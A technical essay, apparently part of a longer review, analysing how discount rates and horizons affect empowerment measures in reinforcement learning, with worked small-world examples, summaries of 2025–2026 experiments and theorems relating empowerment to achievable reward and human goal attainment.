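From the near fork, the agent is always in the room it chose when the reading is taken, so the capacity is 2 bits. In the long corridor, the reading comes at the third step or later with probability γ², and it then shows which of sixteen rooms the agent picked. Otherwise it shows only a stretch of corridor. The capacity is therefore 4γ² bits, which equals the discounted sum for λ = γ.

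*The Geometry of Empowerment* starts the count at time 0, so with probability 1 − γ the reading shows the starting state, which the agent can't influence. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues count from the first step, as the examples here do. Counting from time 0 lowers the fork to 2γ and the corridor to 4γ³, which leaves their order unchanged. The effect is less simple when the agent can stay where it started. In a room with two cells at γ = 0.5, the agent has 1 bit counting from the first step but only 0.32 bits counting from time 0, because finding the agent in its first cell no longer shows that it chose to stay there.

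### The choice that remains

Both constructions give the back-and-forth world a settled value. The agent in the hall controls which room it is in at odd steps and controls nothing at even steps. The odd steps have a total weight of

(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ)

so the hall has 1/(1 + γ) bits, and each of the two rooms has γ/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 these are 0.53 and 0.47 bits. The hall stays ahead at every γ below 1, and both values approach half a bit as γ approaches 1. The discounted sum has such a limit in every finite deterministic world. The set of states that the agent could be in must eventually repeat itself, either by staying the same or by going round a cycle, and the sum approaches the average over that cycle.

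Turner and colleagues' objection that empowerment may have no limit therefore doesn't apply here. Their objection about arbitrariness still does, because we now have to choose between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.75 instead of between n = 2 and n = 3. An agent that seeks high empowerment enters the near fork if γ = 0.7 and the long corridor if γ = 0.75.

As with POWER, a small error in the rate now makes little difference. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.75 increases the corridor's value only from 1.96 to 2.25 bits. Schneider and colleagues also report that their results depended strongly on n but hardly on λ, which they fixed at 0.95. This is a good practical reason to prefer their measure in worlds like theirs, but it doesn't show that λ is unimportant in general. In a small grid with a wall and a door, Ji and colleagues found that empowerment peaked in different places at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95.

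Taking the limit as λ approaches 1 would avoid choosing a specific value of λ, and it works better than letting n grow. Although every cell in the maze approaches the same average, the unnormalised sum keeps the differences between cells at short horizons. Once λ is close enough to 1, the ranking stops changing and depends on the total of these differences. But the limit also removes the penalty for delay, so the million-step corridor again ranks above the near fork.

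A better answer is to use the agent's own discount rate in the measure, if it has one. This partly meets the objection that empowerment ignores how patient the agent is. For an agent with γ = 0.75, both discounted measures are higher in the corridor, although POWER is higher at the fork.

### What a single reading cannot show

Neither construction distinguishes the tied world from the free one. Both worlds have 1 bit at every horizon, so the discounted sum, which averages over horizons, is 1 bit for both, whatever the weights.

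The random reading takes a little more working out. In the tied world the agent has two skills, which lead through different black states to different red ones, so a reading at any time identifies the skill and is worth 1 bit. In the free world it has four. A reading at the first step shows which black state the agent chose, and a later reading shows which red one, but no reading shows both. Its value is

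(1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 1 = 1 bit

at every γ. The agent's second choice adds nothing, since whoever learns about one choice learns nothing about the other. Changing the distribution of reading times wouldn't help either, because the weights would still add up to 1.

The random reading does answer another of Turner and colleagues' objections, that a count of reachable states ignores how long the agent can stay in each. At their junction, the discounted sum and the random reading both give 1.58 bits if the agent can stay in any of the three places. In the slippery version, where the agent slides down from the upper place, the discounted sum is still 1.58 bits. Under the random reading, the agent is at the top with a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the capacity falls to 1.17 bits at γ = 0.5 and 1.03 bits at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the upper place's contribution to the capacity approaches zero,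 which is reasonable for a place that the agent can only pass through.

### Why the random reading never gives more

The slippery junction is an instance of a general relation. If both measures allow the same policies as input and use the same rate, then

I(Z; S_T) ≤ I(Z; S_T, T) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ I(Z; Sₜ) ≤ (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ max I(Z; Sₜ)

The left-hand side, maximised over skills, is empowerment at the random time, and the right-hand side is the normalised discounted sum. In the first step, the receiver also learns when the reading took place, which can't reduce what it knows about the skill. The equality holds because the time is independent of the skill, so one can average the information over the possible times. In the last step, the agent can use a different set of skills for each horizon.

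Either inequality can account for the whole gap. Suppose the agent enters one of two rooms on its first step and then has to change rooms at every later step. At any known time its location reveals its first move, so the discounted sum is 1 bit. A receiver who doesn't know the time can hardly tell the two skills apart. One skill puts the agent in the left room at odd steps and the other at even steps. At γ = 0.9, the odd steps have a total weight of 0.53 and the even steps 0.47, so the random reading gives about 0.002 bits. Whether that is the right answer depends on whether the agent has a clock. If it does, the time belongs in its sensor state, and the two measures agree.

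The other inequality matters when short-term and long-term options compete. Suppose an agent can step into one of four early rooms, which all lead to the same yard on the second step, and it stays there. Or it can step into a passage and then into one of four late rooms, where it also stays. It has five possible places at every horizon, so the discounted sum is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But an agent that enters an early room gives up the late ones, so no single set of skills makes full use of both. At γ = 0.5 the random reading gives 2 bits, even though the agent's place is always enough to tell whether it has taken one step or more.

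The table gives both measures, in bits, with the same rate for λ and γ.

| Start | Sum, rate 0.5 | Random time, rate 0.5 | Sum, rate 0.9 | Random time, rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near fork | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long corridor | 1 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Hall in back-and-forth world | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Tied world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Free world | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slippery junction | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1.03 |
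| Forced room changes | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Early or late rooms | 2.32 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.21 |

The relation doesn't hold between the published versions, because Schneider and colleagues use fixed action sequences as input and Ji and colleagues use skills. In the exclusive-or world, the agent has to see a coin before it can control the final state, so a fixed plan has no influence at any horizon and the discounted sum is 0. If the final state is permanent, an agent that reacts to the coin has γ bits of influence over the state at the random time.

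### Discounting empowerment that the agent collects

A discount rate can also enter from outside. A programmer can treat the empowerment of each state as a reward, pay it out at every step, and have the agent maximise the discounted total

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

Here γ determines how much the agent values having empowerment later, but not the horizon over which each state's empowerment is measured.

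Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use this arrangement with a fixed n inside the measure. Their agent operates a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, and play, which keeps the display responding to its buttons. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every n and every discount rate between 0 and 1, the best policies are exactly those that never inspect. After the start, an agent in play mode has 1 bit of empowerment at every other step and an agent that inspected has none, so play gives a higher discounted total at any of these rates.

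That result comes from the lopsided choice in their example. Between the near fork and the long corridor, both numbers matter. The fork pays 2 bits once, and its rooms pay nothing because the agent can't leave them. What the corridor pays depends on n:

- With n = 1, only the last cell before the rooms has any empowerment. The total is 4γ², and the corridor wins above a γ of 0.71.
- With n = 2, the last two cells have 4 bits each. The total is 4γ + 4γ², and the corridor wins above 0.37.
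- With n = 3, all three cells have 4 bits, and the corridor wins at any γ.

The outer discount therefore can't replace the horizon. Combined with a long horizon, it even rewards delay. If n is large enough for the agent to reach the rooms from every corridor cell, empowerment is 4 bits at each step before the agent has to choose, so each added cell raises the total.

Ji and colleagues discount in both places with the same γ. Their agent seeks states from which its skills would control a state about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and it discounts future visits to such states by γ too. The definition of empowerment doesn't require the two rates to be equal. An appendix to *The Geometry of Empowerment* adds another rate, β, for an agent that draws a new skill at random intervals. There, γ sets how long each skill lasts, and β sets how many skills ahead the measure extends.

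### A soft horizon

An older proposal makes the cut-off less sharp without discounting. Anthony points out in his thesis that two states can have the same 3-step empowerment even if one leads only to dead ends and the other to places with many further options. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv therefore split the future into two parts, which they compare to how a game player examines a few moves precisely and has only a rough idea of what follows.

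Anthony and colleagues' soft-horizon empowerment has n planned steps followed by m less definite ones. The agent first extends each n-step sequence with every possible sequence of m further steps and calculates the capacity of the whole (n + m)-step channel. It then scores each n-step sequence by adding up how much its extensions contribute to that capacity. Separately, it averages over the extensions to get a rough distribution of where each n-step sequence might lead, and it groups sequences whose distributions overlap. Anthony and colleagues call these groups strategies. The agent keeps the sequence with the best score from each group.

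This method distinguishes the tied and free worlds in how it groups first steps into strategies. With n = 1 and m = 1, going to b₁ and going to b₂ lead to different red states in the tied world, so they count as different strategies. In the free world, either red state can follow either step, so the two steps have identical distributions and belong to one strategy. But this grouping shows only that the first step doesn't restrict which red state the agent can reach next. The scores come from the capacity of the 2-step channel, which is 1 bit in both worlds.

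The horizon does not fade gradually either. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can step to the near fork or to the start of the long corridor, with n = 1. If m is 1 or 2, there are five possible final places, four of them reached through the fork. The step to the fork scores 1.86 bits and the step to the corridor 0.46. At m = 3 there are twenty possible final places, sixteen of them reached through the corridor, and the step to the fork scores 0.86 bits and the step to the corridor 3.46. The reversal is as abrupt as before, but it now happens at a certain value of n + m.

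Anthony and colleagues suggest that their method may remove the need to fix n in advance. Their box-pushing puzzle gives little support for this, because extending m from 3 steps to 5 changed the agent's preferred plan from clearing a doorway to leaving the box untouched. The analyst must also choose how many strategies to keep, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with m.

### Discounting a path step by step

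To separate the tied and free worlds, a measure has to credit both of the agent's choices. The step-by-step formula for trajectory capacity does so, and it can take a discount:

D(s) = max over p(a) of [I(A; S′ | s) + γ × average of D(S′)]

Tiomkin and Tishby's *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* uses a recursion of this kind. With the discount, the tied world scores 1 bit and the free world scores 1 + γ bits, so the free world scores higher for every γ above 0. The near fork still scores 2 bits and the long corridor 4γ², so the corridor scores higher only when γ is above about 0.71, the same threshold as before.

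When the agent observes the complete state, the formula gives the capacity of a channel whose output is the whole path up to the random time T. The random reading used only the last state of that path. A choice made on the first step always shows up in the path, and one made on the second step shows up with probability γ.

Some discounted recursions lack this property. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues train a value function that also adds up information with weights γ, γ² and so on. At each step, a trained guesser uses the starting state and the current one to estimate which skill the agent is using. But each term in the sum depends on only one later state, and the total is a lower bound on the information in a single random reading. Even a perfect guesser would give 1 bit in both worlds.

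Measuring information over the whole path also means that pointless back-and-forth movement counts again. An agent shut in a room with two cells can add a bit at every step, so its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) bits. This total is finite, unlike the undiscounted one, but it exceeds the near fork's 2 bits when γ is above 1/2, and it reaches 100 bits at γ = 0.99.

If only stationary policies are allowed, the total for the smallest room, which has two cells, is log₂(1 + 2^γ). This stays below log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and so always below the fork's total. But a three-cell room still overtakes the fork at a γ of about 0.33, even though the room has lower POWER.

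## What do agents do when they maximise empowerment over short and long horizons?

Arithmetic on the small worlds above showed that an agent's preferred state can change with n or γ. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 used larger worlds, where agents have to learn which states give them control. Only two varied the timescale. The others kept it fixed, but they show how much an agent's behaviour also depends on which variables its sensors register.

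### A door and a key

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues mapped empowerment in an 8 × 8 grid with walls and a narrow opening they call a door. They read the agent's state at a random time, which, counting from time 0, is on average one step ahead at a discount rate of γ = 0.5 and 19 steps ahead at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.5, empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of the space on either side. At γ = 0.95, the door had the highest values.

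Counting reachable cells shows why looking further ahead can favour a door. Suppose a one-cell door joins two rooms of 5 × 5 cells. An agent in the centre of one room can reach 22 cells within three steps and 27 within four. An agent in the doorway can reach 19 and 29. The first agent soon runs out of new cells in its own room, while the second can still reach new cells in both rooms. This count doesn't explain why the door in Ji and colleagues' grid already did well at γ = 0.5, so the layout probably matters too.

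Ji and colleagues explain the effect of a door by the time saved. They prove that empowerment at a random time measures how much sooner an agent reaches a future state if it commits to a skill. At the near fork, an agent that draws one of its four skills at random on each attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular room, while an agent that keeps using the right skill needs one. The logarithm of this ratio, log₂ 4, gives the fork's empowerment of 2 bits. Similarly, someone in a doorway has to commit to one side to reach places there quickly.

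One limit of the doorway experiment is that Ji and colleagues present its results as coloured maps, for only two values of γ. Another is that they approximated the set of possible skills by drawing random rewards and finding the best policy for each, which can miss some skills and underestimate empowerment.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues let an agent act on such a map. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a 5 × 5 grid, with a key at the top. It could enter the areas beside the hallway only if it carried the key. With γ = 0.99, the agent fetched the key before settling on the central square, because without the key the centre gave it access to much less of the grid. Fetching the key took the agent away from the centre for several steps, so patience may have mattered. Ji and colleagues tried only one discount rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a less patient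 agent would have left the key behind.

### Preparing for a task that comes later

Schneider and colleagues tested the idea of preparedness more directly. Their agent first learned to seek high empowerment in a grid, with no other reward, and then had to learn to reach a goal. An agent that had learned to keep its options open might learn to reach the goal sooner than one without this training.

For the main comparison, they used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to high rewards. They gave some agents empowerment at a fixed horizon as their first reward and others the discounted sum with λ = 0.95. They then trained each agent separately on every possible goal, for a total of 835 training runs per algorithm.

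Agents first trained to maximise empowerment learned their goals with less data than agents without this training. Short fixed horizons helped less, and performance also fell when the horizon was too long, as one would expect if the landscape becomes flat. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the discounted sum was most effective. They report the gains as learning curves and don't give a single figure for the speed-up.

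The discounted sum probably did well because it includes both short and long horizons. With λ = 0.95 and an episode of 32 steps, horizons of five steps or fewer have about 28% of the total weight, and the average horizon is about 13 steps. Nearby walls therefore still affect the total even when the longest horizons no longer distinguish between states. But an analyst who had already found the right fixed horizon might gain little from using the discounted sum instead.

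The advantage also depended on the learning algorithm. It was largest for REINFORCE and for a related algorithm that estimates the value of each state. Practising on empowerment gave no clear improvement with PPO, a more advanced algorithm. It helped DQN, which learns the value of each action, to learn faster and end with better results, although the difference was fairly small. Unlike the first two algorithms, PPO and DQN worked from images and faced randomly chosen goals, so the algorithm may not be the only reason the results differed.

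The REINFORCE agents practised for 16 million steps, as many as they later trained for on each goal, so the saving is worthwhile only if the agent will face several goals or if practice takes few resources. In a noisy version of the grid, where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time, Schneider and colleagues compared only a fixed horizon of 5 steps with no practice. Practice helped there too, but they did not test whether the discounted sum keeps its advantage when actions are unreliable.

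In a comparison of two ways of using empowerment, one group of agents copied the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity in each state, and another sought out states with high empowerment. Both groups then learned faster than untrained agents, and the second group learned fastest. This supports the original proposal to use empowerment as a motive.

### Using skills to estimate empowerment

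A grid is small enough for a program to calculate empowerment in every cell beforehand. A robot or a character in a large game has far too many states for that. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues therefore train two policies together, in a method they call Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE). One policy learns skills, whose variety indicates how much control a state offers. The other policy learns to reach states where that estimate is high. Training repeats the following cycle:

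1. The empowerment-seeking policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
2. The program then draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out from wherever the agent is. This takes another 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game.
3. A trained guesser tries to identify the skill from the state where it began and a later state, which the program picks at a random delay set by γ. The skill policy earns more reward the better the guesser does, so it learns skills with recognisably different results.
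4. The program averages the expected reward of eight random skills from a given state. This average is the estimate of the state's empowerment, and the empowerment-seeking policy receives it as a reward.

In theory the estimate is a lower bound, but in practice the neural networks that compute it introduce errors. The switch in the middle of each episode matters because the agent needs to practise its skills in the places it might go. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the same starting state instead, the empowerment-seeking policy no longer reliably reached the useful places.

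They tested the method in four settings. Two use a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", in an arena with a ball. The third, BuilderBench, has a robot gripper and three cubes. The fourth, Craftax-Classic, is a fast version of Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game where players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies.

| Setting | Variables that count | γ | What the empowerment-seeking policy does | What the skills do |
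|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joints and positions | 0.99 | Goes to the middle of the arena | Take the ant in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | 0.99 | Goes to the ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the cubes | 0.99 | Moves the gripper to the cubes and stays there | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | Inventory | 0.95 | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

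In the three robot settings, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that use fixed action sequences. VIM, from *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trains a guesser to recover the agent's actions. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the world in which the capacity has an exact formula. Neither worked well. Both left the ant almost motionless in the first setting. LatentGCE sometimes got the ant to the ball, but then the ant kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do less with it. In BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but didn't keep the gripper near them.

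This difference can't be attributed to the horizon, because the methods also differ in whether the agent can react to what it senses, in how they estimate information and in the learning algorithm. VIM used a horizon of 30 steps and LatentGCE one of 100, while SEE used random delays averaging about 100 steps. Ji and colleagues chose the shorter horizon for VIM because its training was unstable. LatentGCE had roughly the same timescale as SEE and still did much worse, so a long horizon is not sufficient. Ji and colleagues also had to write much of the code for VIM and LatentGCE, because no complete public version existed.

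A fixed horizon can work well in a narrower task. Chung and colleagues dropped a simulated hopping robot onto the ground and gave its controller no objective except empowerment. The robot recovered from the fall and balanced in a crouch, which gave it more control than standing fully upright. A standard empowerment controller failed to stabilise the same robot.

In Craftax-Classic, SEE agents completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training. The best figure that Ji and colleagues cite for earlier methods without a task reward is about 5.5. They did not run VIM or LatentGCE in this game. The comparison also somewhat favours SEE, because the billion steps exclude the simulation used to train its guesser, which adds 0.9 steps for every step counted.

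The agents collected wood, built a crafting table and made tools from what they had gathered. Early in training, some built shelters out of plants and tables, and agents learned to avoid or kill zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complex things. This is good evidence that a motive to keep control can lead agents to prepare usefully without instructions.

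The number of achievements is weaker evidence of how much empowerment the agents had. During training, SEE gradually adds a correction that turns the skill reward into a proper estimate of information. Without the correction, agents completed more than 9 achievements, but the reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. With the full correction from the start, they completed far fewer. The number of achievements can therefore change without a matching change in empowerment, so a high score in the game doesn't establish that an agent has come close to maximum empowerment.

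### Choosing which variables count

Ji and colleagues limited empowerment in Craftax-Classic to the inventory, and deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. If health counted, an agent would gain empowerment from being able to set its health to any level, including a low one, so it might learn to injure itself. Health still matters indirectly when only the inventory counts, because a dead agent can't change its inventory. The restriction applied only to the changes that the guesser could use to identify a skill, and the agent's policies still received all the usual observations.

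In the two ant settings, this choice affected what the skills spread around the arena. They spread the ant itself when all 42 variables counted, and the ball when only the ball's position counted. The difference in where the ant went before using its skills is harder to interpret, because the ball in AntSoccer started at the centre of the arena and an ant heading for the centre would also have approached the ball.

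Researchers also have to choose how precise the guesser is. In the robot settings, a sensitive guesser can tell skills apart by tiny, useless movements. Ji and colleagues added noise to the guesser's input to hide such differences and restricted the guesser's form. When they allowed a more flexible form, the empowerment estimate in the Ant setting went up while the ant's behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under the standard method.

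These decisions put some knowledge of the task back into a measure that was meant to need none. Someone chose to count control over a ball but not over a knee joint. Such choices are reasonable, but they mean that the impressive behaviour in these experiments comes from empowerment over well-chosen variables. A better timescale couldn't have replaced them, because no value of γ would make an agent prioritise control over its tools above control over the exact level of its hunger.

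### Two sources of food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the clearest example of an agent that does not travel far. The agent lives in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It loses one unit of energy per step and dies when its energy reaches zero. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only when it gets there.

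An agent that maximised 5-step empowerment went to one of the food sources and explored only a small area around it. Another agent followed the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varying its actions over the whole future. With γ = 0.99, it looked about 100 steps ahead. It travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, exploring when it had plenty of energy and heading for food when it was running low.

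The paper attributes the empowerment agent's limited range to its short horizon. This is plausible, since the two sources are eight steps apart and the agent looks only five steps ahead. But the empowerment and occupancy agents also had different objectives, and the behaviour of a third agent in the same experiment suggests that the objective matters more. That agent followed active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred and informative states. It used the same γ as the occupancy agent, 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps, but its deterministic version also settled at a single source.

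A longer horizon for the empowerment agent would have distinguished between the two explanations. The paper mentions that a horizon of 10 steps would include the other source, but rejects it because it would take too much computation. The agent might not have travelled more at that horizon, though. An agent with enough energy can reach any cell of the grid from any other within 10 steps, so its position alone would no longer give it a reason to move. Only differences in energy and expected food would.

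The evidence that the timescale changes behaviour therefore comes mainly from Schneider and colleagues' learning curves, with some support from the doorway maps, and both used small grids. None of these researchers gave an agent a permanent choice between a few options nearby and many options later, where the horizon matters most in theory, or tested whether the best timescale for empowerment depends on how patient the agent is in its later task. Schneider and colleagues' agents discounted rewards at 0.99 throughout, so their success with λ = 0.95 is little evidence of how that value would suit an agent that needs results within a few steps. Training SEE in AntSoccer at several values of γ, with the same sensors and learning algorithm, would be a simple first experiment.

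## Does more empowerment mean that more goals can be achieved?

In their survey chapter, Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motive that does not depend on any task but produces behaviour useful for many tasks. They cautioned that the state an agent wants to reach may have low empowerment. At the near fork, for example, the best of the four rooms is worth entering, even though an agent inside it has 0 bits of empowerment. Schneider and colleagues' learning curves support the hypothesis in small grids. Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine how far it holds in general.

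### The radius of what an agent can bring about

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, potential empowerment is the radius of the set of distributions that an agent can produce for its state at a random time. Ji and colleagues measure this radius with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)]

which is the average, over states drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes the state than q does. Take the agent whose three actions each work 80% of the time, with 10% for each wrong outcome. The central distribution gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The divergence from it is 0.8 log₂ 2.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.66 bits for every action, which is the capacity of this channel. The divergence isn't an ordinary distance, because swapping p and q changes it, here to 0.74 bits.

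The theorem says that

E(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

where p ranges over all the distributions that the agent can bring about from s. In a finite world these form a solid with flat faces. The skills that achieve the maximum information all lie at corners of this solid, equally far from the centre, and the centre is their weighted average.

Anthony and colleagues had found only a correlation between empowerment and centrality. The theorem is exact and also covers noisy worlds, but it defines centrality differently, by how distinguishable the agent can make its futures. The theorem contains no rewards, so it can't show by itself that a large radius is useful.

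### The reward that empowerment guarantees

To connect the radius with goals, Ji and colleagues suppose that an agent has already learned a set of skills when it finds out what the reward function is. The agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward and carries it out without learning anything new. Let J(s) be the reward it gets this way from state s, averaged over random reward functions. Then

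J(s) ≥ I(Z; S_T | s) / (c√(2π))

where Z is the skill, S_T is the state at the random time, and c ≈ 0.80 is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x for positive x. The information is in nats. Each bit therefore guarantees a reward of about 0.34, and with the most informative skills the number of bits is the state's potential empowerment.

The proof compares the best skill with any single skill and with the average of all skills. The agent can always do at least as well as the better of these two. Since rewards are symmetric around zero, the better one is worth half the average gap between them. Skills that convey a lot of information must differ from their average, so the gaps can't all be small.

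The theorem assumes a finite number of states whose rewards are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. An agent without a choice therefore gets 0 on average. In the simplest version, the variance of each reward equals the number of states. Ji and colleagues chose this scaling so that splitting every state into two halves that the agent visits equally often doesn't change how much the agent's total reward varies.

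The table applies the bound to an agent that can choose any one of several outcomes with certainty, where no other states count.

| Outcomes | Empowerment | Guaranteed reward | Actual average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The bound holds in every row, but it falls further below the actual value as the number of outcomes grows. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in their own test worlds. They also found that the bound is closer to the actual value when actions are more reliable, so it is most informative for an agent with strong control over a few outcomes.

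If the skills include every policy, J(s) equals γ times POWER (the average achievable value) for the same distribution of rewards. Empowerment at a random time then gives a lower bound on POWER at the same discount rate, which is another reason to use the agent's own γ in the measure.

### More empowerment, less reward

A guaranteed minimum doesn't establish that the state with more empowerment gives more reward. An agent that can choose between two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of empowerment, while the agent whose three actions work 80% of the time has 0.66. If the rewards of the outcomes are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the better of two is 0.564 on average and the best of three is 0.846. The agent with three unreliable actions gets 0.7 times 0.846, or 0.592, because 0.7 is the difference between its chance of reaching the outcome it aims for and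 its chance of reaching any particular other one. It therefore gets more reward on average than the first agent, despite having less empowerment.

Expected reward falls in proportion to the probability that an action misses its intended outcome, but even a small chance of a miss makes outcomes much less informative about the action. Three unreliable outcomes give a higher average reward than two sure ones if each action works more than 7/9 of the time (about 78%), but they give more empowerment only above about 90%. Between these two values, an agent that seeks empowerment chooses the state with the lower average reward. The 7/9 threshold also holds for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

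Ji and colleagues illustrate the reversal with actions that work about 77% of the time, just below that threshold. Their example depends on giving rewards a variance of 3 when there are three outcomes and 2 when there are two. With equal variances, the two sure outcomes would have the higher expected reward, 0.564 against 0.550. If both sets of outcomes belong to the same world, the reversal still occurs, but it requires slightly more reliable actions than theirs.

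### Differences that don't matter

The guarantee does not hold in continuous worlds. For example, a thermostat with 1,024 settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, and a sensor that can distinguish them all, would give its user 10 bits of empowerment over the temperature, but everyone in the room would be equally comfortable at every setting.

Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states. If all the states an agent can choose lie within a distance ε of some point, the rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2ε. But the agent can have any number of skills within that small region, and in a continuous world its empowerment can be infinite. The finite theorem avoids this case because it assumes that each state's reward is independent, so two neighbouring states are as likely to differ in value as two distant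 ones.

Assuming that rewards are independent also rules out the common case where goals concern only a few features of the world. When rewards vary more in some respects than in others, Ji and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance of any combination of rewards, so the guaranteed reward is zero if even one combination never varies. The actual reward may still be positive, but Ji and colleagues construct worlds where it is also zero, however much empowerment the agent has, because the outcomes the agent can choose between always have equal rewards.

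An agent's goals can also concern outcomes it controls poorly. If reward varies only among the three unreliable outcomes in the earlier comparison, an empowerment-seeking agent still goes to the two reliable ones, where its choice doesn't affect its reward. Ji and colleagues conclude that they have only partly answered Salge and colleagues' hypothesis.

### Influence, recognisable goals and attainable goals

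Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a human who already has a goal. A robot tries to help her but doesn't know which of N goals she is pursuing. Their paper compares three measures of her position.

- Empowerment is her greatest possible influence over the whole path of states, when she can react to what she sees. It doesn't refer to her goals.
- Goal revelation is the mutual information between her goal and the path, which is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens.
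- Individual power, which Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2026, depends on how likely she is to attain each goal if she pursues it. Its formula is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the probability of attaining goal g, discounted for delay, and the exponent ζ, at least 1, gives extra weight to reliable attainment.

Individual power depends on patience, because a goal t steps away counts for at most γᵗ. If each final room is a possible goal, the long corridor has more individual power than the near fork when γ is above about 0.71 for ζ = 2, and above about 0.79 for ζ = 3. The analyst therefore has to choose ζ as well as γ.

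Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the measures are linked by a chain of bounds:

minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

If the human usually attains whatever she pursues, an observer can guess her goal from what she attained. Fano's inequality converts the accuracy of that guess into a minimum amount of information that the path must carry about her goal, assuming that her goals are equally likely beforehand and that no path satisfies two of them. The upper bound holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the path can't carry more information about the goal than her actions can transmit.

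Empowerment is necessary for attaining many different goals. Someone who can reliably attain whichever of four separate goals she has must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. But no amount of empowerment guarantees that she can attain those goals.

In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for a human over the next three steps. One set has seven switches that affect nothing she wants. The other lets her reach any of her four goals.

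| Working controls | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 4 of 4 |

The switches give her eight options at each of three steps, including doing nothing, so she has 8³ = 512 paths. With the goals, she can go to one of four at any of the three steps, or to none, which gives 13 paths. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore activates the switches. Counting only final states doesn't change its choice, since the switches give 6 bits and the goals 2.32. If whole paths count, a longer horizon widens the gap in favour of the switches. Over ten steps, they give 30 bits and the goals 5.36.

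A second example shows that a goal can be revealed without being attained. A device has two buttons, one for each of two goals, and each button works 90% of the time. Somebody then swaps the wires. If the human keeps pressing the same buttons, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much about her goal as before, 0.9 bits, but she never attains it. If she noticed the swap and changed buttons, she would attain her goals as often as before. This is a reason to measure what she could do separately from what she currently does.

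To test cases less contrived than these examples, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions with randomly chosen probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and goal revelation identified the same best state in 57.8% of environments, while goal revelation and the minimum set by individual power did so in 41.8%. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the most goal revelation also had more empowerment than about 98% of the others. Empowerment was thus a good guide when every outcome was a possible goal, which is not the case in the example with the switches.

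Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the language model Claude drafted the text and did the derivations under one author's direction. A reader can check the two examples by hand.

### What people prefer when they don't know the goal

Whether an unreliable option should count as much as a reliable one is partly a matter of taste. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) studies how people differ on this and defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet.

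Degree-ℓ empowerment takes the highest probability with which any single action leads to each possible next state, and combines these probabilities into one number. The parameter ℓ determines how much certainty matters. Values above 1 favour states the agent can reach for certain, while values below 1 favour having many states it might reach. At ℓ = 1, the measure ranks situations by expected reward.

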